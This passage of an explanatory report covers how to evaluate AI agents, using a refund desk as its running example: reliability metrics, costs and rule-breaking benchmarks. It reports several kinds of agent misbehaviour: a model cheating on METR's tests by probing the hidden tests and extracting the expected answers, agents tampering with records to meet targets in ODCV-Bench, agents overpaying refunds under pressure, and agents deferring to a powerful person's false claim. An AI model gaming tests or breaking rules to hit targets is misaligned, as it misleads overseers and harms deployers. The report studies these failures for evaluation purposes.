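If the refund agent's success rate drops from 70% to 56% when customers phrase their requests differently, its robustness is 0.8. The formula compares only totals, so an agent could still score 1 if it solved a quite different set of tasks after the rewording.

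Calibration measures whether confidence matches results. The testers sort N answers into groups by stated confidence, and for each group b, with n_b answers, they compare the average confidence c̄_b with the success rate ȳ_b:

calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.8. If it reported 70% every time, it would score a perfect 1, but staff would have no idea which answers to check. Discrimination captures that second quality. It is the proportion of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence:

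discrimination = (pairs ranked correctly) / (successes × failures).

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and ties usually count as half. Discrimination matters more than calibration for a shop that wants to send doubtful cases to staff. The shop can correct confidence that is uniformly too high, but if the agent's confidence doesn't rank successes above failures, the shop can't use it to pick out the doubtful cases.

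The overall predictability score combines both qualities using the Brier score, here calculated as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. It also depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.79 at 70% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either case. A rising predictability score may therefore reflect only rising accuracy.

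### What improved

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The parts moved differently:

| Measure | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Little improvement | Little improvement |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | Near the maximum for most models | High for most models |
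| Robustness to rewording | Most leading models lose little accuracy | Several models lose a lot |
| Calibration | Better in newer Claude models, but overconfidence is severe | Clearly better in newer models |
| Discrimination | Generally better in newer models | No clear improvement, and some recent models are worse |

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Rule-breaking, which they scored separately, was rarer in recent models.

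The improvement in discrimination on τ-bench started from a low base. The researchers found that, for most models, the answers with the highest confidence were no more accurate than a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. With most of these models, a refund desk would gain little by using the agent's own confidence to decide which cases need a person.

The high scores for handling faults are less impressive than they look. Rabanser and colleagues set 20% of tool calls to fail, but in their published outline of the code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls. The researchers also say that the changes they introduced cover only some of the disruptions an agent would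 meet in use.

They acknowledge other limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents could do, and they used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The choice of measures and their weights depends partly on judgement. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

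Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is also consistent, but argue that the pattern of failures still matters when accuracy is lower. The pattern matters less in practice as models improve, because there are fewer failures. Even an erratic agent has a pass^8 of 92% if it is 99% accurate on every task.

### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. In *SABER*, Cuadron and colleagues describe a task in which a passenger's flight is delayed. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The passenger wants neither, so the agent should issue nothing, but the answer key included a $150 certificate. In a shop task, the policy allows an item to be exchanged only for a different version of the same product, but the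 correct answer was listed as exchanging an item for itself. An agent that followed the policies would fail both tasks.

Discarding flawed tasks has a large effect on scores. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* results, the best of 13 agents had an accuracy of 58.8% on all 50 airline tasks, while the best accuracy on the 26 sound tasks was 83.1%. Some of the discarded tasks had wrong passenger details in the answer key, some were ambiguous, and some were impossible because they asked for changes to flights on past dates.

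Removing the faulty tasks also improved calibration for almost every agent. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense, since an agent can fail a faulty task the same way every time.

Random errors in a benchmark's answer key mostly add noise, but an error that contradicts the policy does more damage. If the key rewards an agent for issuing certificates the airline doesn't owe, a vendor that tunes its agent to raise its score would be teaching it to issue them. The benchmark then gives the vendor an incentive that conflicts with the deployer's interests, even if no contract mentions the benchmark.

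Changing an agent's scaffold can affect its score as much as correcting the answer key. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard team found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when it ran on a scaffold built around Claude Code instead of the team's own. After fixing some grading errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved. The earlier score was for one combination of model, scaffold and grader, and deployers may not use any of them.

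In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) ran two agent systems once on each of 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 15 percentage points. On 23 prompts with more detailed records, each system fully completed 26%, and the outcome labels in the two sets of records did not always agree. Salman and colleagues therefore want every result to come with a record of the run and the scoring that produced it, and they use "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions.

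### Three scores for one model

An agent can also pass a test by bypassing the check. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that mostly involve software. A 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time.

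METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

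| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test. METR judged the model's capability from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

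It makes sense for a deployer to count cheating as failure, because a refund agent that marks a case as solved by editing its status has not helped the customer. Estimating the most a model could do is harder, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. No single figure meets both needs, so it is more useful that METR gives all three figures than if it gave only one.

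### Model judges

Programs can compare databases, but they can't easily decide whether an explanation was clear or whether an agent gave in to an emotional appeal. Many testers use a model judge for these questions. It reads the whole record of a run, so it can find faults that don't show in the final state, such as the skipped identity check. It can also review thousands of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to look for violations. They instructed it to quote evidence and consider the context. For example, refusing to cancel a booking is correct if the policy forbids the cancellation, whatever the customer wants. The researchers list the judge as a limitation and leave comparison with human verdicts to future work, so the error in their violation rates is unknown.

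The judge's instructions defined an error scoring 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity, but the later conversion treated it as medium and gave it half the maximum weight. The harm figures therefore look milder than the judge's labels would suggest.

The standard way to check a judge is to have people grade a sample of the same runs without seeing its verdicts. Overall agreement is a poor measure of the judge when violations are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. It would agree with a perfect human grader 94.9% of the time, which is less often than a judge that never flagged anything (97%).

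The judge's reported violation rate would be 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.6%, more than twice the true rate, and only about a third of its flags would be right. If testers know both error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (0.0755 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 3%. To estimate the two error rates, people have to read some of the runs the judge passed as well as those it flagged. They should repeat this after any change to the judge, the agent or the instructions, because an agent that writes more persuasive closing messages may lead the same judge to pass more runs it should flag. Human graders also make mistakes, so when they disagree with the judge, they should reread the record before concluding that the judge was wrong.

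### From the test to the refund desk

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's mix of tasks. If the refund agent solves 90% of simple requests and 40% of disputed ones, it scores 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. It would solve 80% in a shop where four in five requests are simple, and 40% in a department that handles only disputes. A deployer can calculate the success rate for its own mix only if the tester publishes results by type of task and the deployer's disputes resemble the benchmark's.

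Results from controlled tests may not hold in deployment. In τ-bench, the customers are language models following a script, and the database doesn't change on its own. According to *Agent-Diff* (2026), simulated services let testers repeat a run exactly but can leave out how real business software behaves, while live services are realistic but change over time, which also changes the right answers. A business can test under conditions closer to its own by replaying past requests on a copy of its systems, but the replayed customers can't react to anything new the agent writes.

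Small tests also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If an agent completed 130 independent runs without leaking a customer's data, the true leak rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Five runs on each of 26 tasks also total 130, but runs of the same task aren't independent. If every run of a task ended the same way, the test would amount to 26 observations, and the upper limit would be about 11%.

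Whether a success rate is high enough depends on whether someone checks the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. Salman and colleagues relay METR's caution that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can operate independently, or show that an organisation can delegate every shorter task. They add that passing a benchmark shows technical capability under stated conditions, while productivity and economic value have to be measured inside the organisation. For example, an agent that passes every refund task may still save the shop nothing if staff reread each case before the money goes out.

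## Recorded runs: what a successful task costs

Whether staff can afford to reread every case depends on what the agent, the staff and the mistakes cost. The agent's cost can be calculated from its records, starting with the tokens it uses.

### From tokens to attempts

An agent calls its model many times during one task, and the provider bills each call for the tokens the model reads (input) and writes (output). If those tokens cost r_in and r_out each, an attempt with k calls costs

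C = Σᵢ (r_in Iᵢ + r_out Oᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where Iᵢ and Oᵢ are the numbers of tokens read and written in call i.

The number of input tokens grows faster than the number of calls because a simple agent resends the whole conversation with every call. Suppose a refund request takes ten calls, each sending 3,000 tokens of instructions and adding 500 tokens to the conversation for the next call. The input then totals 10 × 3,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 52,500 tokens. With twenty calls it would total 155,000, about three times as many.

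Providers cache text they have recently processed and charge less to process it again. *The Harness Effect* (Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) puts the discounted rate at about a tenth of the list price. If a share h of the input qualifies, the average input price is r_in(1 − 0.9h). At $3 per million tokens, the 52,500 tokens cost 16 cents without the discount and 3 cents if 90% of them qualify. Even with the discount, rereading cached text was the largest cost at every stage of the work for a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

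To compare vendors on cost, a deployer therefore needs to know how many tokens the agent uses and how many of them qualify for the discount, as well as the price per million tokens. Both token counts depend heavily on the vendor's software.

### From attempts to successes

Suppose an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p. Someone who keeps trying until the task succeeds always pays for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. The expected number of attempts N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and the expected cost of a success is

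c/p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare language models. If the refund agent costs the shop a total of $0.80 per request (another invented figure) and succeeds 70% of the time, each success costs $0.80/0.70 = $1.14.

The derivation assumes that somebody notices every failure at no cost. If checking each answer took $2 of staff time, the cost per success would be (0.80 + 2)/0.70 = $4.00.

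It also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This is true of the erratic agent described earlier but not of the steady one, which fails the same requests every time, so retrying them wastes money. Dividing the steady agent's total bill by its successes still gives $1.14, but this average of past spending can't be used to forecast what the next unsolved request will cost.

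For a task that a model never solves, c/p is infinite. Erol and colleagues deal with this by letting a human expert step in whenever that is cheaper. In their tests of older models, the best model depended on the task's difficulty. A correct two-digit addition cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On hard competition mathematics, with the expert as a fallback, each problem cost an average of $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model.

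Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 coding tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The gap was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. They suggest that models keep searching and retrying because they can't reliably detect when they can't solve a task. If the refund agent cost 65 cents per successful attempt and $1.15 per failed one, the average would still be 80 cents per attempt. The cost per success, including the failed attempts, would be $1.14, but a vendor that counted only successful runs could advertise 65 cents.

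### The full cost

Running cost per success leaves out the cost of dealing with failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the agent solved 700, handed over 180, answered 90 wrongly and paid 30 wrong refunds. Suppose having a person handle a request costs $6 and repairing a wrong refund costs $50, including settling the case properly.

| Item | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
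| Requests the agent attempts | 1,000 | $0.80 | $800 |
| Requests people redo | 270 | $6 | $1,620 |
| Wrong refunds people repair | 30 | $50 | $1,500 |
| **Full cost** | | | **$3,920** |

That is $3.92 a request, compared with $6 if people handled everything. The agent accounts for a fifth of the total. The saving disappears if repairs average about $119 each, because (6,000 − 800 − 1,620)/30 = 119.33, so a shop needs to know its repair costs to tell whether the agent is saving it money.

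The 270 requests include the 90 from customers who received a wrong answer and left. If those cases go unnoticed, nobody redoes them, and the shop records a cost of $3,380 instead of $3,920. The agent then looks cheaper because the customers bear the cost of the undetected failures.

Reviewing answers before they go out would catch both kinds of mistake. Staff would read the 820 cases the agent didn't hand over, then handle all 300 failures at $6 each. If reviewers catch every mistake and each review costs v, the full cost is 800 + 1,800 + 820v. This is below $3,920 only if v is less than about $1.61. If rereading a case takes as long as handling it, v is $6 and the total is $7,520, so the shop would do better without the agent.

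Running cost per success can also fall while the full cost rises. Suppose the vendor changes the agent's instructions so that it guesses instead of handing cases over. Of the 180 guesses, 60 are right, 90 produce wrong answers and 30 produce wrong refunds. Successes rise to 760 and the running cost per success falls from $1.14 to $1.05. But the full cost rises to 800 + 180 × 6 + 60 × 50 = $4,880, so a vendor judged on running cost per success would get a better result while the shop lost money.

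At these prices, handing over a doubtful case costs $6 and a wrong refund costs $50, so the agent should hand over when the chance of a wrong refund exceeds 12% ($6 / $50). An agent can follow this rule only if it can roughly predict when it is likely to be wrong, and most of the models in the repeatability tests couldn't.

### Accuracy divided by cost

Mehta proposes a summary figure as part of CLEAR, a framework for evaluating business agents whose name stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. It is called cost-normalised accuracy:

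cost-normalised accuracy = 100 × accuracy / cost per task in dollars.

An agent that solves 20% of tasks at $0.01 each scores 2,000 percentage points per dollar, while one that solves 90% at $0.10 each scores 900. Few deployers would want the first agent. If a person has to redo each failure for $6, the first agent costs 0.01 + 0.8 × 6 = $4.81 per task and the second costs 0.10 + 0.1 × 6 = $0.70. The first is cheaper only if a failure costs less than about 13 cents.

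Mehta lists cost per success as a separate measure, but in cents it is 100 divided by successes per dollar, so running cost per success ranks the two agents in the same order, at 5 cents and 11 cents. The "quality per dollar" that Sayed Ali and colleagues report is the same kind of ratio. These ratios make sense where a failure is obvious at once and its only cost is another attempt, which is not the case at a refund desk.

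### Plotting cost against success

The alternative is to keep cost and success separate and plot one against the other for each agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for measuring both in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). According to Mehta's summary, they showed that simple baselines could outperform complex agents at a fiftieth of the cost. Their later Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source of the $171 and $1,577 bills mentioned earlier, records costs alongside accuracy. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of agent software using current models, plots scores against tokens used.

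An agent is dominated if another is at least as good on both cost and accuracy and better on one of them. The agents that remain form the Pareto frontier, along which higher accuracy always costs more money. Two of the six agents in Mehta's results are dominated, and this table shows the other four. The last three columns add the cost of failures, at three assumed prices, to the cost of the run.

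| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Total if a failure costs $6 | Total at $100 | Total at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | **$2.05** | $29.97 | $59.67 |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | $2.93 | **$29.34** | $57.44 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 | $4.53 | $30.57 | $58.27 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | $6.67 | $31.02 | **$56.92** |

The best agent depends on how much a failure costs. Plan-Execute costs 97 cents more per task than Domain-Tuned and solves 1.6 more tasks per hundred, so each extra success costs about $61. That is worth paying if a failure costs $100, but not if a person can do the task for $6. Domain-Tuned ranks first on cost-normalised accuracy whatever a failure costs.

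These totals illustrate the method but are weak evidence about the agents. With 300 tasks, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is larger than the whole range of success rates in the table. Mehta's labels are also unreliable. The paper marks an agent called ReAct-GPT-o3 as on the frontier, although Domain-Tuned beats it in every column. It also labels Reflexion as dominated by Plan-Execute, although Reflexion solves more tasks.

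An agent can also dominate another when both fail, if it uses fewer resources. In the more detailed part of their comparison, Salman and colleagues found that NanoBot dominated OpenClaw on 18 of 23 prompts, based on the outcome and the resources used. On ten of those 18, both systems failed and NanoBot used less time and memory. NanoBot dominated on eight of the ten prompts where at least one system achieved something.

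### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can cost quite different amounts. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair tasks. In the extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a spread of only 1.34 times when the instructions were identical, and none of the tested instructions changed the spread. A deployer can expect costs to differ by a factor of about 1.3 to 2, with occasional runs far outside that range.

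Those occasional runs matter for budgets because the bill depends on the average cost per run. If nine runs cost 50 cents each and the tenth costs $3.50, the typical run costs 50 cents but the average is 80 cents.

Extra spending doesn't reliably bring better results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent repeatedly opened and edited the same files. This supports a spending limit per task, although a limit will also cut off some runs that would have succeeded.

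The cost of a task is hard to predict. Human ratings of difficulty help only a little. About one in nine tasks that experts thought would take more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes. Bai and colleagues also asked the agents to inspect each task and estimate their own token use. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. For two older Claude models, producing the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

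When the vendor bills by the token, the deployer bears this uncertainty and pays for failed runs too. A fixed price per task moves the risk to the vendor, which then has a reason to stop runs that are making no progress, but also to give up early on hard cases.

### The software around the model

The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, determines how much text the agent resends, when it retries and when it stops. *Finding the Right Fit* ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 120 tasks with five scaffolds. The total bill ranged from $70 to $162, or $0.59 to $1.35 a task. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the total ranged from $12 to $44 across four scaffolds. PI was the cheapest scaffold for all five models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were also run with their developers' own scaffolds. These are costs per attempt, so a more expensive scaffold could still cost less per success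 if it solved enough more tasks.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40 between scaffolds, but only by a factor of 1.0 to 1.3 with a model upgrade. The test had only 50 tasks, too few to distinguish the success rates, but a fortyfold gap in tokens is too large to result from a few lucky runs. The other comparisons found much smaller gaps, so this is an extreme case.

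Sayed Ali and colleagues tested six models on the same 22 tasks, changing only the scaffold. The average cost fell from $0.21 to $0.12 a task, and quality, as graded by model judges, went from 0.78 to 0.81, which they treat as no change. They all work for Writer, which sells the new scaffold, and they compared it with Writer's previous scaffold, which they ran only once. On average, the scaffold mattered more than the choice of model, as they say, but the new scaffold saved 33% for Gemini 3.1, slightly less than the 36% saved by switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest.

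The average also hides a task that got worse. On a research task with many steps, the cost fell from $0.61 to $0.33 while the score fell from 0.80 to 0.60. If the score is read as a success rate, the cost per success fell from $0.76 to $0.55, even though the failure rate doubled. The new scaffold is the better choice for that task only if each failure costs less than $1.40 on top of the cost of the run.

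A technique that saves money with one model can waste it with another. Sayed Ali and colleagues attribute part of their savings to compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, compaction raised GPT-5.5's cost per task from $0.34 to $2.67 because the agent kept rechecking its work. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied average costs by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

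A more expensive design may perform better only because it spends more. *SwarmBench* (2026) controls for this by giving a single agent the same average budget as a group of agents and letting it revise its work until the budget is spent. The group, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its coordinator, still did better on three of four kinds of task. Equal-cost comparisons are a sensible default for any vendor that claims its more elaborate product is worth the price.

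### Whether completed tasks are getting cheaper

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finished work, since a newer model may cost less per token but use more tokens. Zhu (2026) tried to measure both in *The Price of Intelligence*. After adjusting for the capability of the models on sale, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

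Zhu finds no established decline in the cost of a completed task. One version of the index falls by 38% a year and another rises by 120%, and the interval for every version includes zero change. Zhu reported a decline in an earlier draft but withdrew the claim. The main obstacle is that each model's token use was measured only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that measurement to all the earlier months. The calculation also multiplies prices by output tokens alone, so it probably misses much of an agent's bill, because agents reread so much text.

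Other estimates, which measure different things, show costs falling steeply. Zhu cites work by Emberson and Roodman for the research group Epoch AI, which finds that the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance has become about thirteen times cheaper each year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier, too few to confirm or refute this. Erol and colleagues found that between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on another. Those were single questions, not tasks for agents. A deployer benefits from such a fall only if it keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model.

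Researchers also disagree about whether high costs per task will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress relies increasingly on letting models compute for longer on each task, which adds a cost to every use. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI accepts that this cost can be significant in the short run but doubts that it persists, because the price of any given level of capability falls quickly. They can both be right about different tasks. The hardest tasks that models can do may stay expensive while last year's hardest tasks, such as refund requests, become cheap.

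If the agent's price dropped thirteenfold, from 80 cents to 6, the shop's full cost per request would fall only from $3.92 to $3.18. In both cases, $3.12 goes to paying people to redo failed requests and repair wrong refunds.

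## Controlled tests of rule-breaking and safe failure

At $50 each, the 30 wrong refunds cost the shop almost as much as the 270 requests that staff redid. Other mistakes are harder to price, such as showing one customer another customer's address, and the success rate may not record them at all. An agent can complete a task by breaking a rule, and it can fail at one without doing any harm:

| | No violation | Violation |
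|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeds** | The agent checks the customer's identity and pays the correct refund | The agent pays the correct refund but skips the identity check |
| **Task fails** | The agent hands the case over with nothing changed | The agent pays a refund the shop doesn't owe |

The success rate counts only the first row. A deployer that wants to know about the right-hand column has to measure it separately.

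### Rate, severity and their product

The safety score from Rabanser and colleagues is 1 − V × S. V is the violation rate, the share of tasks with at least one violation, and S is severity, the average weight of the worst violation in each of those tasks. If the refund agent's 30 wrong payments are its only violations and all are medium, it gets the 0.985 of the earlier example. That looks excellent, although it stands for $1,500 of repairs in 1,000 requests. Very different records produce the same score:

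| Violations in 1,000 tasks | Violation rate | Severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 low | 6% | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| 30 medium | 3% | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| 15 high | 1.5% | 1 | 0.985 |

The weights make a high violation four times as bad as a low one, but in a real shop a low violation might lead to an apology and a high one to a lawsuit. Severity can also rise even when the agent improves. An agent with 40 low and 10 high violations has a severity of 0.4, and if its vendor eliminates all the low ones, severity rises to 1. Publishing the number of violations at each level avoids both problems.

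An overall average would hide even more, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of theirs. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, doubling the wrong payments from 30 to 60 would lower the safety score from 0.985 to 0.970 but the average by less than 0.004. A gain of 0.015 in consistency would cancel that out. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint, so that an agent must pass on safety regardless of its other scores. The constraint needs a numerical limit, because no test can prove that an agent never breaks a rule.

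In the τ-bench airline tasks, their model judge looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common for every model. The most recent leading models committed far fewer violations than older ones. High-severity violations were rare, although the conversion error mentioned earlier makes violations look less severe than they were. A wrong amount usually changes the final database, so most of these cases probably already count as failures in the success rate.

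The newer results don't support Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's claim that such violations are among the most persistent gaps in reliability. Their source for it is an earlier edition of this work, with 14 models.

### Targets that conflict with rules

An agent has a reason to break a rule when it cannot reach its target honestly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios built around this conflict. Each scenario gives the agent a role, a set of rules, a multi-step task and a measurable target. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 invitations a day, but only 30 patients in the database meet the medical criteria. The agent can report the shortfall or tamper with the records. Nearly half of the scenarios concern health care, and the rest cover areas such as finance, logistics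 and research.

Every scenario comes in two versions. The first instructs the agent to make sure that it reaches the target, while the second only states the target and why it matters. The current edition tests 12 models, with one run per version. Four model judges rate each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a deliberate violation. No judge's rating counts for its own model's runs. These are seven of the 12 results:

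| Model | Violation rate | Target mandated | Target only stated | Average rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 16.7% | 15.8% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 1.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 1.82 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 69.2% | 56.4% | 2.56 |

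Nine of the 12 models had violation rates of 25% or more. The average rating differs from severity as defined above because it covers all runs, including those in which the agent was only negligent. Llama 4 Maverick has less than half the violation rate of gpt-oss-120b but a higher average rating, which suggests that it was often negligent without committing a violation.

Across the 473 pairs with both runs complete, agents broke a rule in 34% of the versions that mandated the target and 29% of those that didn't. The benchmark has no version without a target, so it can't show how many of these violations the target caused. In 30 pairs, the agent broke a rule only in the version that didn't mandate the target. Li and colleagues call this "proactive deception", a strong term for a difference that could be partly chance, since each version was run only once.

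The violation rate depends heavily on the scenario. In two of them, the agent must check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. The violation rate was 66.7% when the report was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. A benchmark with more scenarios like the journal submission would make every model look worse, so the results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them misbehaves.

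Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. In 247 of the 298 runs with violations (83%), the model judged its own behaviour wrong. A deployer could therefore try having a second copy of the model review the work before it takes effect. The 83% doesn't measure how many honest runs this reviewer would also stop.

Newer models were not reliably safer. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. None of the other seven model families showed a change clearly larger than chance. A deployer that switches models has to repeat its safety tests, even if the new model has a higher success rate.

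The benchmark's creators describe it as a stress test that can't estimate failure rates in real use or certify a model as safe. The scenarios are synthetic and take place in a command-line environment with a single scaffold. No human checked the judges' verdicts. At least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5% of runs, but judges can also agree when they make the same mistake.

### Permitted payments that add up to a violation

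Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran a test more like the refund desk. A simulated customer contacts five service agents in turn, asking each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent may pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy limits the total to $40 per customer per quarter. Ten models each played the agents six times, three times under mild pressure to meet performance targets and three times under strong pressure.

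| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which permitted payments together broke the limit | 21 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Average total paid | $62.83 | $71.96 |
| Time target met | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The extra payments didn't help the agents meet the time target. They did raise the customer satisfaction score, but only because the simulation calculated it from the money paid. A payment above a threshold of $10 to $15 added two points on a five-point scale, and paying nothing subtracted one. Looking up the customer's history took six simulated minutes, and most agents had only six to ten minutes for the whole case. Together, the two targets therefore rewarded paying without checking the history, and agents checked it less often under strong pressure.

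Strong pressure raised the share of runs with a breach by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 30. The strong version combined firmer instructions, dashboard warnings and messages from managers, so the test can't separate their effects. The mild version used the same time and satisfaction targets, so its 21 breaches don't show what the agents would do without targets.

Unlike the rules in ODCV-Bench, which are in the agent's instructions, the $40 limit was in a handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. In the 48 runs that exceeded the limit by any route, the agent that crossed it could see the earlier total 69% of the time but had searched the policy only 12.5% of the time. In many of the breaches, then, the agent had failed to look up the rule, which a deployer can fix without changing the model. After an automated repair of the workflow's controls,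 none of 20 new runs with one model exceeded the limit.

The test also shows that the violation rate depends on what testers count. Every payment in the 47 breaches was within the individual agent's authority, so the rate per payment is zero, while the rate per customer is 78%. The measured rate also depends on the detection method. In another test by Ma and colleagues, agents passed restricted information to an employee who wasn't entitled to it. A program that searched for exact matches found this in 36% of runs, and a model judge that also recognised paraphrases found it in 78%.

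In a third test, agents investigated a service outage after someone had told them a false cause. When that person was a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and appraisal, the agents closed the case in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 minutes for other sources. They also opened fewer records and repeated the false cause in 20% of cases, compared with 1.7% when it came from an intern. Closing time alone would have been a misleading measure of performance, because the worst investigations were also the fastest.

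### A simple model of the conflict

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, describe the conflict between target and rule with a formula. They assume that the agent chooses the action a with the lowest loss:

L(a) = P × p_fail(a) + λ × v(a).

P is the pressure to reach the goal, which grows with the work remaining and shrinks with the resources left. The chance that the action misses the goal is p_fail, λ is the penalty for breaking a rule, and v is 1 if the action breaks one and 0 otherwise. If the best permitted action fails with probability p₁ and the best forbidden one with probability p₂, the agent breaks the rule when

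P × (p₁ − p₂) > λ.

The paper gives the simpler condition P > λ, which is correct only if the permitted action is certain to fail and the forbidden one is certain to succeed. Jiang and colleagues call their equations conceptual abstractions, so the equations don't predict what a particular agent will do, but the idea behind them has a practical use. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids and only a completed request counts as reaching the goal, no permitted action can reach it, so p₁ is 1. If a handover also counts, p₁ falls and the agent has less reason to break the rule.

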